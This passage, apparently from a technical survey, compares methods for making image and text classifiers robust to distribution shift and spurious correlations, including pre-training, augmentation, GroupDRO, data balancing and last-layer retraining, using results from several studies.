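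Four of the six datasets show simple objects: dSprites, Shapes3D (computer-generated solids in a room), MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) and SmallNORB (toys). The other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The table gives the overall ranking for each shift. "Standard augmentation" means random crops and colour changes.

| Shift | Best methods | Other methods that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | Standard augmentation, pre-training |
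| Low-data drift | Pre-training | CycleGAN, standard augmentation, most domain generalisation methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pre-training, standard augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other ready-made augmentation |

DANN was the best of the invariance objectives, but these methods rarely did much better than ready-made augmentation.

CycleGAN suits spurious correlations because it can break them directly. The DeepMind team used CycleGAN, with the colour label of each training image, to repaint the shapes in random colours, then trained the classifier only on the repainted images. If the repainting is good, colour no longer predicts shape. DANN used the same colour labels, but a near-perfect correlation makes the label frequencies very different in each colour domain. Almost all red images are ellipses, so features that cannot separate red images from green ones cannot separate ellipses from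 hearts either. This probably explains why DANN did better under the other two shifts.

IRM's weak results under spurious correlation are less conclusive. The team tried penalty weights no higher than 10, whereas DomainBed's search went up to 100,000. The team also chose models using validation data with the same correlation as the training data, which favours networks that use colour. This problem affects CycleGAN less, because its classifier never trains on the original images.

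In a further experiment, adding noise to the labels left the ranking of methods much the same. In another, with less training data, ready-made augmentation did poorly, while pre-training and CycleGAN kept their advantage.

### Colour changes that help and colour changes that hurt

The results behind these rankings differ widely between datasets. Under unseen data shift, pre-training was best on the simple-object datasets but not on the two realistic ones, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, the best networks were a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and a simple fully connected network.

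Accuracy also depends on which attribute is the label. On dSprites, every method was almost perfectly accurate when the task was to name the colour of shapes absent from training, instead of the shape of objects in a colour absent from training.

The effect of augmentation varied just as much. The DeepMind team tested the operations in RandAugment one at a time and found none that always gave a large improvement. Inverting the colours improved accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but lowered it on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. Colour jitter was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17.

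Stain colour jitter greatly improved Gao and colleagues' accuracy on the same dataset, which seems to conflict with the last result, but the two kinds of jitter change colour differently. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, the attribute missing from the training data is the object's colour, so almost any recolouring supplies useful variation. On tissue slides, colour also shows which structures absorbed which dye. Generic jitter changes the colours without regard to the dyes, so it can produce images that no laboratory would produce and weaken contrasts that help to identify a tumour. Stain jitter varies only the amounts of dye, which is much closer to how hospitals differ.

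In the attribute framework, a good augmentation approximates p(x | y₁, …, y_K) for new values of an irrelevant attribute. The DeepMind team therefore advises starting with ready-made augmentation if it resembles the real variation, and learning the transformation from data if it does not. Generic augmentation can still help on Camelyon17, where RandAugment as a whole improved results by ten points in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

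### Invariance objectives on pre-trained backbones

The DeepMind comparison tests pre-training but never combines it with an invariance objective, so such an objective could still make a pre-trained network more robust. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests this combination by fine-tuning seven pre-trained models on five datasets with five training methods: ERM with augmentation, two kinds of mixup, GroupDRO and CORAL. CORAL and GroupDRO use the same augmentation as ERM. The study covers 1,330 trained networks.

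Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the kind of bird. The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. The next table shows how much ERM's score varied across the seven pre-trained models, and the mean score across those models for three training methods.

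| Dataset | ERM, lowest to highest | ERM, mean | CORAL, mean | GroupDRO, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 76.3–88.5 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.5–39.1 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 36.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 85.5–93.9 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 28.4–40.9 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 18.0 |
| DomainNet, accuracy | 40.9–49.8 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 37.8 |

Changing the pre-trained model moved ERM's score by 5 to 13 points, whereas replacing ERM with CORAL moved the mean by at most 1.6 points. On iWildCam, CORAL improved on ERM with six of the seven models, which agrees with the 1.8-point gain in WILDS. On DomainNet, CORAL gained 4.7 points with one model and lost half a point on average with the other six.

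On Camelyon17, three of CORAL's seven scores are identical to mixup's, down to the standard deviations, probably because of a copying error. On the other four models, CORAL averaged one point more than ERM. For DomainNet, Liu and colleagues report a CORAL mean of 45.7, but the seven scores they list average 46.1.

In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that specialised methods add nothing to well-tuned ERM. Their main comparison does not support this, because it uses an Inception-ResNet for ERM, while most of the results for other methods came from weaker backbones. An appendix makes a fairer comparison, using the Inception-ResNet for every method. ERM averaged 82.7% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 81.8% for DANN, 81.3% for CORAL and 72.4% for IRM. Most of ERM's lead over DANN came from OfficeHome,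 and the two were 0.1 points apart on PACS.

Ordinary training choices had larger effects in these experiments. On PACS, augmentation raised the Inception-ResNet's mean accuracy from 86.5% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose six points on sketches and fell one point on photographs. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent raised mean accuracy by 11 points. This gain may not carry over to other settings, because Adam was very sensitive to the learning rate, and DomainBed's ERM reached 85.5% with Adam and a smaller backbone.

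### A newer comparison with and without pre-training

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended the DeepMind framework to shifts that occur together, such as a spurious correlation with colour and unseen backgrounds. They evaluated 26 methods and trained more than 100,000 networks. They trained almost every method both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, so their results separate the effects of pre-training, augmentation and invariance objectives.

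Five of their eight datasets are controlled, meaning that the researchers chose the attribute frequencies. These are dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, and two datasets of photographs, one of faces and one of clothes. The other three are iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. CausIRL is an invariance method with two versions, one based on CORAL and the other on MMD.

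| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Augmentation, mean of four methods | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment, the best of the four | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 64.2 | 82.0 | 54.4 | 68.1 |
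| CausIRL with MMD | 57.6 | 80.8 | 48.9 | 65.9 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

On the controlled datasets, pre-training raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 19 points. Augmentation added 7.4 points when the model was trained from scratch but only 2.2 when it was pre-trained, so the benefits of the two methods partly overlap. Neither IRM nor CausIRL added more than two points, with or without pre-training.

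The pre-training effect was large in part because the training sets were so small, with between 49 and 1,600 images. Few networks can learn to recognise clothes from a hundred photographs without pre-training. Augmentation also helped on these small sets, which conflicts with the DeepMind finding that ready-made augmentation does poorly when data are scarce. Neither study explains the difference.

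Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation performs best overall on real-world data as well, but this depends on the baseline. They state that all methods use a ResNet-18, yet the memory use they list for the augmentation methods on iWildCam equals that of their ResNet-50 and is more than three times that of their ResNet-18. If the ResNet-50 is the right comparison, augmentation lowered mean accuracy by 1.4 points when models were trained from scratch and raised it by only 0.5 with pre-training. AutoAugment still gained 2.5 points with pre-training, while IRM lost almost ten.

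Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts and low-data drift the easiest. Adding a second shift to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy. Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others. This is compatible with the DeepMind result that the best method varies, since several methods can help with every shift even if their ranking changes.

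Zero-shot models such as CLIP did better than most trained methods when the training data contained a spurious correlation, even when those methods started from ImageNet weights. A zero-shot model never trains on the task data, so it cannot learn the correlation from that data. But on the real-world datasets, these models averaged only 32.2%.

### Why the pre-training results differ on Camelyon17 and iWildCam

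Jeon and colleagues found that pre-training gave large benefits on both datasets where the DeepMind team found little or none. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 86.8% on Camelyon17 and from 53.4% to 66.8% on iWildCam.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The DeepMind team trained for up to 200,000 steps on these datasets, while Jeon and colleagues trained for at most 10,000, with the same batch size for their ResNets. Longer training gives a network that starts from random weights more time to catch up with a pre-trained one. If so, some of the benefit Jeon and colleagues measured is faster learning rather than greater robustness.

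The choice of pre-trained model also matters. On both realistic datasets, the DeepMind team used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on the standard ImageNet labels. Of the seven pre-trained models in Liu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of model had the lowest ERM score on Camelyon17 and the second lowest on iWildCam. The next table compares it with four others, using ERM with augmentation throughout. MoCo and MAE learn without labels, MoCo by matching altered copies of the same image and MAE by reconstructing hidden patches.

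| Pre-trained model | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K labels | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 36.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K labels | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 |
| ViT, MAE | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 |

Pre-training on the larger labelled dataset, ImageNet-21K, raised the ResNet-50's score by more than eight points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam. MAE was the best model on satellite images and close to the best on tissue images, but the worst on images of wild animals. Liu and colleagues suggest that MAE's patch reconstruction suits images full of small details, whereas recognising an animal requires features learned from object labels. They do not test this explanation separately.

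Liu and colleagues trained no network from scratch, so their study can't measure the benefit of pre-training itself, only differences between pre-trained models. It does suggest that the DeepMind exceptions might not hold for a different kind of pre-trained model, which could have changed the ranking.

### When classes and domains go together

On Waterbirds, a dataset built around a spurious correlation, GroupDRO beat ERM by 5.5 points on average and was the best method on six of the seven pre-trained models. It has no invariance penalty, but its weighting requires knowing the background of every training image. GroupDRO halved the score on iWildCam, which has hundreds of cameras and many rare species.

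Leave-one-domain-out tests contain little of this kind of correlation, because every source domain usually includes every class. Sivaprasad and colleagues introduced such a correlation into PACS. A network trained on paintings of all seven classes reached 61.7% accuracy on sketches. When they replaced the painted giraffes in the training data with sketched ones, the network labelled every test sketch a giraffe and its accuracy fell to 13%. Yet by a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the new training data were closer to the test data than before. Similarity between source and target therefore does not ensure good accuracy if it is confined to one class.

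They built a benchmark on this idea, in which the network trains on every domain but each class is missing from one randomly chosen domain. ERM with the Inception-ResNet scored 79.6% on PACS, compared with 89.1% in the usual leave-one-domain-out test.

One invariance method, GRL, did help here. Like DANN, it trains features against a domain classifier. It reached 86.2% on PACS, although it had scored below ERM in the usual test. A new method, IDFM, reached 88.8% by hiding the one-third of final features that matter most for identifying the domain. Across all six datasets, ERM averaged 67.2%, GRL 69.6% and IDFM 70.9%.

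These gains fit the view that removing domain information helps when that information has become a shortcut to the label. But the results also depend heavily on the implementation. DANN uses the same backbone as GRL and much the same principle, yet it scored 74.4% on PACS, five points below ERM.

### Simple images and model selection

The DeepMind evidence for pre-training comes mainly from pictures of single objects. Researchers can control one attribute at a time in such datasets, but the datasets also favour methods that need to know the attribute in advance, because colour or lighting angle is easy to record. For CycleGAN on Camelyon17 or iWildCam, the attribute was the hospital or camera, and these differ from one another in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues' work on the WILDS datasets and the three real-world columns in Jeon and colleagues' detailed results are therefore the most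 relevant evidence for deployment.

The studies also used different validation data to select models. The DeepMind team used data from the source distribution, except under unseen data shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where it used data from the separate hospital and cameras that WILDS provides for validation. When the team repeated those tests with source validation data, the relative performance of the methods was similar. Liu and colleagues also used the WILDS validation sets, but used source validation data for DomainNet.

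Sivaprasad and colleagues selected checkpoints by target accuracy (an oracle) in their experiments on backbones, optimisers and augmentation, which inflates ERM's headline result. In a separate check on PACS, checkpoints selected this way averaged 88.9%, close to the 89.1% in their main comparison. Checkpoints selected on source data averaged 86.6%, only about one point above DomainBed's ERM with a ResNet-50. The risk of selecting a poor checkpoint was greatest on sketches, where accuracy still ranged from 65.0% to 85.1% between checkpoints after the training loss had levelled off. The checkpoint selected on source data reached 83.2%.

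## What pre-training can and cannot fix

In these comparisons, pre-training raised accuracy a great deal on some datasets and very little on others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a rule of thumb to explain the difference. They argue that pre-training can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in the task's training data, but does not remove biases the model learns from those data, such as reliance on a spurious correlation.

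The rule depends on a distinction between two kinds of shift. A shift is in-support if every test input could plausibly have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support if some could not. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A test set with mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs is an in-support shift, because the training set contains a few such pictures. A test set of night-time pictures is an out-of-support shift if all the training pictures show daylight. The two kinds correspond closely to the correlation and diversity shifts of *OoD-Bench*.

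### A theorem for logistic regression

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of the rule for a linear classifier. The classifier gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts from initial weights w₀, which are either random or the result of pre-training, and uses gradient descent to minimise the logistic loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y · w·x))

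where the sum runs over the training examples (x, y). The theorem assumes that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the input space, so some features never vary in training. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, the weights then converge to

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

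The proof relies on each training example changing the weights by a multiple of its own input. All these changes lie in W, so training never alters the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Within W the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The initial weights therefore have no effect on the score of a test input inside W, but they can change the score of an input outside it.

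A two-dimensional example shows both effects. Every training input has a second coordinate of 0. Four inputs have a first coordinate of 1, and three of these are positive. Four have a first coordinate of −1, and three of these are negative. The first weight converges to ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever its initial value, because at that value the classifier gives the majority label on each side a probability of three quarters, which matches the training data. The second weight keeps its initial value, because every training input multiplies it by zero. The next table gives the score of a positive test point at (−0.5, 1).

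| Initial second weight | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | Wrong |
| 2 | 1.45 | Correct |
| −2 | −2.55 | Wrong, with more confidence |

Pre-training that sets the second weight to 2 corrects the error. The test point (−0.5, 0) lies inside the training subspace, and its score is −0.55 in all three cases. So if that point is also positive, no choice of initial weights will help.

The last row of the table has a counterpart in real networks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Hadi Salman and colleagues on networks that classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10. A network pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class that CIFAR-10 lacks, remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. A network trained from scratch was not particularly sensitive to them. Pre-training would therefore do harm if tennis balls began to appear in the test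 pictures.

The theorem covers only a linear classifier with fixed features. In a deep network, pre-training also shapes the features, so when several solutions fit the training data, it could influence which one the network learns. The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum. If every input at 1 were labeled positive and every input at −1 negative, the first weight would grow without limit and eventually outweigh any initial second weight. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, so the evidence for the rule has to come mainly from experiments.

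### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 models pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. The researchers fit a line to the models trained from scratch and measured effective robustness as the height above that line. Some of the pre-trained models were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had an effective robustness of more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's.

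They then altered ImageNet to create four shifts of known type. A tinted image mixes 75% original picture with 25% a single colour.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tint | In-support |
| Label frequency | 500 classes supply 80% of the images, the other 500 supply 20% | Proportions reversed | In-support |
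| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Two pre-trained vision transformers, one of them a CLIP model, had substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones. Gentler ways of fine-tuning, such as training the final layer first, did not change the in-support result. To save computing time, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted each line to a single network saved at different points in its training, a narrower baseline than the 78 models.

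Natural shifts usually mix the two types, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided three test sets into an in-support and an out-of-support part. For each set, they trained a classifier to tell its images from ImageNet's and used the output to estimate

p_train(x) / p_test(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(test set | x)] · [n_test / n_train]

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of images from each source in the classifier's training data. The ratio is small for an image that would be much rarer in ImageNet than in the test set. Images with a ratio below 0.2 went into the out-of-support part.

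| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pre-trained models had much higher average effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support images. The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore reweighted them to match the in-support images in difficulty, measured by how many baseline models misclassified each image. The gap in effective robustness shrank but remained large. The in-support estimate for ImageNet-Sketch is rough because it comes from only 162 drawings.

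On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was very low in both parts, although the method classed four fifths of the images as out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because more of its images are difficult, not because they look unfamiliar. An out-of-support shift therefore makes it possible for pre-training to help but does not guarantee that it will. The DeepMind team's weak results for pre-training when tested on unseen hospitals and cameras are also compatible with this.

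### Training on the worst group

The usual methods for removing any biases that pre-training leaves in place divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of a label and a spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, contains only 56 of the 4,795 training images. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, also has four groups when the task is to decide whether a person is blond. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut.

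GroupDRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the group on which the model does worst:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the average loss on group g. During training, the software gives each group a weight and increases the weights of groups with high loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this can fail in large networks unless the practitioner also limits how closely the network fits the training data. They tried two such limits, a strong penalty on large weights and early stopping, which means ending training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent, for a pre-trained ResNet-50.

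| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group. The loss was close to zero in every group, so GroupDRO had almost nothing to correct. With either limit, a network can no longer fit every image. ERM loses accuracy on the rare groups, while GroupDRO loses a little on the common ones. With early stopping, GroupDRO's average accuracy was one to three points below ERM's.

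### Balancing the data

A simpler remedy is to balance the groups before training. Subsampling discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On CelebA this leaves 1,387 images per group, or 5,548 of the original 162,770. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws those from small groups more often. In both cases, gender no longer predicts hair colour in the data the network trains on.

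*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on two image and two text datasets, with 50 hyperparameter settings each. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for group reweighting, 78.8% for group subsampling and 80.5% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Subsampling was about seven times faster to train.

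Subsampling also seems to work better than reweighting for large networks, even though it throws away most of the data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that, as networks became large enough to fit all their training data, worst-group error rose with reweighting and fell with subsampling. However often training repeats the few counterexamples, a large network can memorise them and still use the shortcut for everything else.

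All these results depend on having group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, the methods' worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. ERM lost 15.6 points, which means that much of its good score had come from selecting models with group labels. IRM had the same difficulty with model selection on Colored MNIST.

### Retraining only the last layer

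Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network that relies on a spurious feature has often also learned the right features. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the kind of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network could recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

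Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), corrects only that layer. It has three steps:

- Train the whole network with ERM on the original, biased data.
- Discard the final layer and compute the features of a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common.
- Fit a new linear classifier to these features by logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and models can use negation words as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and models can use mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as a shortcut for predicting "toxic".

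| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR did about as well as GroupDRO on three of the four datasets, although DFR needs group labels only for the validation data. Like GroupDRO, it lowers average accuracy, because the shortcut is useful wherever the correlation holds. When groups are weighted by their training proportions, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

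*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, to test whether GroupDRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for GroupDRO and 68.8% for ERM before retraining, and 90.0% and 91.1% after. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed for group robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. GroupDRO's advantage therefore lies mostly in how its last layer weights the features.

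Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple, spurious picture in the top half and a harder, informative one in the bottom half. When the top half was a handwritten digit that always matched the label and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, the features contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to work well. It did work when the training data included a few counterexamples (1% was enough). In the theoretical analysis of *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns the informative features only if they predict the label with much less noise than the spurious ones do. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve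 worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Combining pre-training with a remedy for bias

If pre-training and DFR correct different failures, a model should benefit from both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, which combines a shift to later years with differences between world regions. Compared with ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, starting from a CLIP ResNet-50 and applying DFR each added some effective robustness in the worst region, and doing both added the most.

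They also looked at which test images each method corrected, meaning those the baseline usually got wrong and the improved model usually got right. Pre-training and DFR corrected few of the same images, and the combination corrected most of both sets, which supports the view that the two methods address different problems. But the balanced images DFR used on FMoW were also newer than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues point out that retraining on such images adapts the model to the later years as well as to the regions, so some of DFR's benefit here may be unrelated to bias.

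Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on CelebA, with many architectures and kinds of pre-training, and found that better pre-training alone did not remove the gender shortcut. The best worst-group accuracy without DFR was 51%, whereas a large convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reached 92.2% with it. Pre-training still mattered, because on Waterbirds and FMoW a ResNet-50 that started from random weights remained far behind the pre-trained ones even after DFR. The same large network reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, and a smaller version reached 50.6% in the worst region of FMoW, above the best earlier result of 47.6%.

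Another way to remove bias is to fine-tune on different data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a hair-colour dataset from 32 CelebA photographs of women. They used an image-editing model to turn blond hair brown or black and all other hair blond, without changing any pixels outside the hair. The originals and edited copies together made 64 pictures in which only hair colour predicts the label.

A CLIP model fine-tuned on the 64 edited pictures of women gained much more effective robustness than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which gained very little. It also had high overall accuracy. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pictures were also robust, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples, and they transferred less well to pictures of men. A class-balanced set of 64 unedited photographs of women also worked, though less well than the edited set.

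The small dataset may be only part of the reason the CLIP model was robust. The model started as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", and fine-tuning consisted of only 16 updates, all on the same batch of 64 pictures. It may therefore have stayed close to zero-shot CLIP, which had never trained on CelebA's biased labels. In the tint experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a zero-shot CLIP model kept some robustness to an in-support shift when fine-tuning changed it little, though it was less accurate.

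### Cases where pre-training did reduce reliance on shortcuts

Several experiments seem to contradict the rule. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compares networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, all fine-tuned on Waterbirds with ordinary ERM. The table gives their worst-group accuracy in per cent.

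| Network | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base size | 44.6 | 89.3 |
| Vision transformer, small | 46.7 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-50, three times as wide | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 63.5 | 75.1 |

The two sets of transformers also differed in the augmentation used during pre-training, so dataset size may not explain the whole difference. Average accuracy also rose, from 85.9% to 96.8% for the base transformer, and Ghosal and colleagues did not measure how much of the worst-group gain that rise alone would predict. Even so, a 45-point gain in worst-group accuracy is hard to reconcile with the claim that pre-training does nothing about dataset bias.

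The best-studied cases come from language. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models on MNLI (also called MultiNLI) to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In most training pairs that share many words, the second sentence does follow from the first, so a model can use shared words as a shortcut. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. They also trained models to recognise questions with the same meaning and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs that share almost all their words but differ in meaning, often because two words are swapped.

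BERT and RoBERTa are language models with the same architecture, but RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much text.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, trained from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pre-training raised accuracy on HANS from chance to as much as 77.1% but brought no clear gain on PAWS. Tu and colleagues attribute the HANS gain to counterexamples in the training data. In 727 of the 393,000 MNLI training pairs, as in the difficult HANS pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. To test this explanation, they removed pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. After they removed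 6.4% of the training data this way, most pre-trained models fell to near chance on HANS, no better than models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not hurt accuracy.

The PAWS result fits the same explanation. The training data for that task contain only 247 comparable counterexamples, and models learn less from each one because the sentences are longer and more complex. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on challenge examples, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples. Longer fine-tuning also helped. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when ordinary validation accuracy levels off would therefore lose much of the benefit.

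Ghosal and colleagues found a similar dependence on counterexamples in images. When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, leaving about five, a pre-trained ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst group fell to near chance. A small vision transformer's accuracy also declined, but more slowly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard these results as compatible with their rule. They argue that when counterexamples are very rare, the shift is close to out-of-support, and pre-training helps the model extrapolate from the few in the training data. In their own tint experiment, for example, effective robustness was near zero for most strengths of the correlation but rose when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class and the other 10% had a random one.

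This defence makes the rule harder to test, because it turns a sharp distinction into a matter of degree and leaves open how rare the counterexamples must be. Rarity also cannot be the whole explanation. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images in CelebA, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those in Waterbirds. Yet in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, strong pre-training with plain ERM reached almost 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and no more than 51% on CelebA.

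A likely reason is that ImageNet-21K includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues reached 94% with a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K by fitting a last layer to balanced data, without training the backbone on Waterbirds. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning for models with large-scale pre-training. Pre-training thus seems to weaken a shortcut when the model has already learned features that identify the task's classes, and when the training data contain enough counterexamples to the shortcut for fine-tuning to favour those features.

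### Larger models and more data

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, so a much larger model might overcome the same biases. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) gave some reason to expect this, because it found that larger pre-trained models had better worst-group accuracy under ERM. Larger models trained from scratch did no worse than smaller ones.

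Newer results are less encouraging. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models zero-shot, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The datasets were ImageNet, the CelebA hair-colour task and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object can suggest the wrong type of car. A pickup truck might appear in a city street beside a traffic light. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size or by amount of training data matches their ranking by performance. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

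| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pre-training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size barely predicts performance on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, though they did better on UrbanCars about as often as they did worse. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

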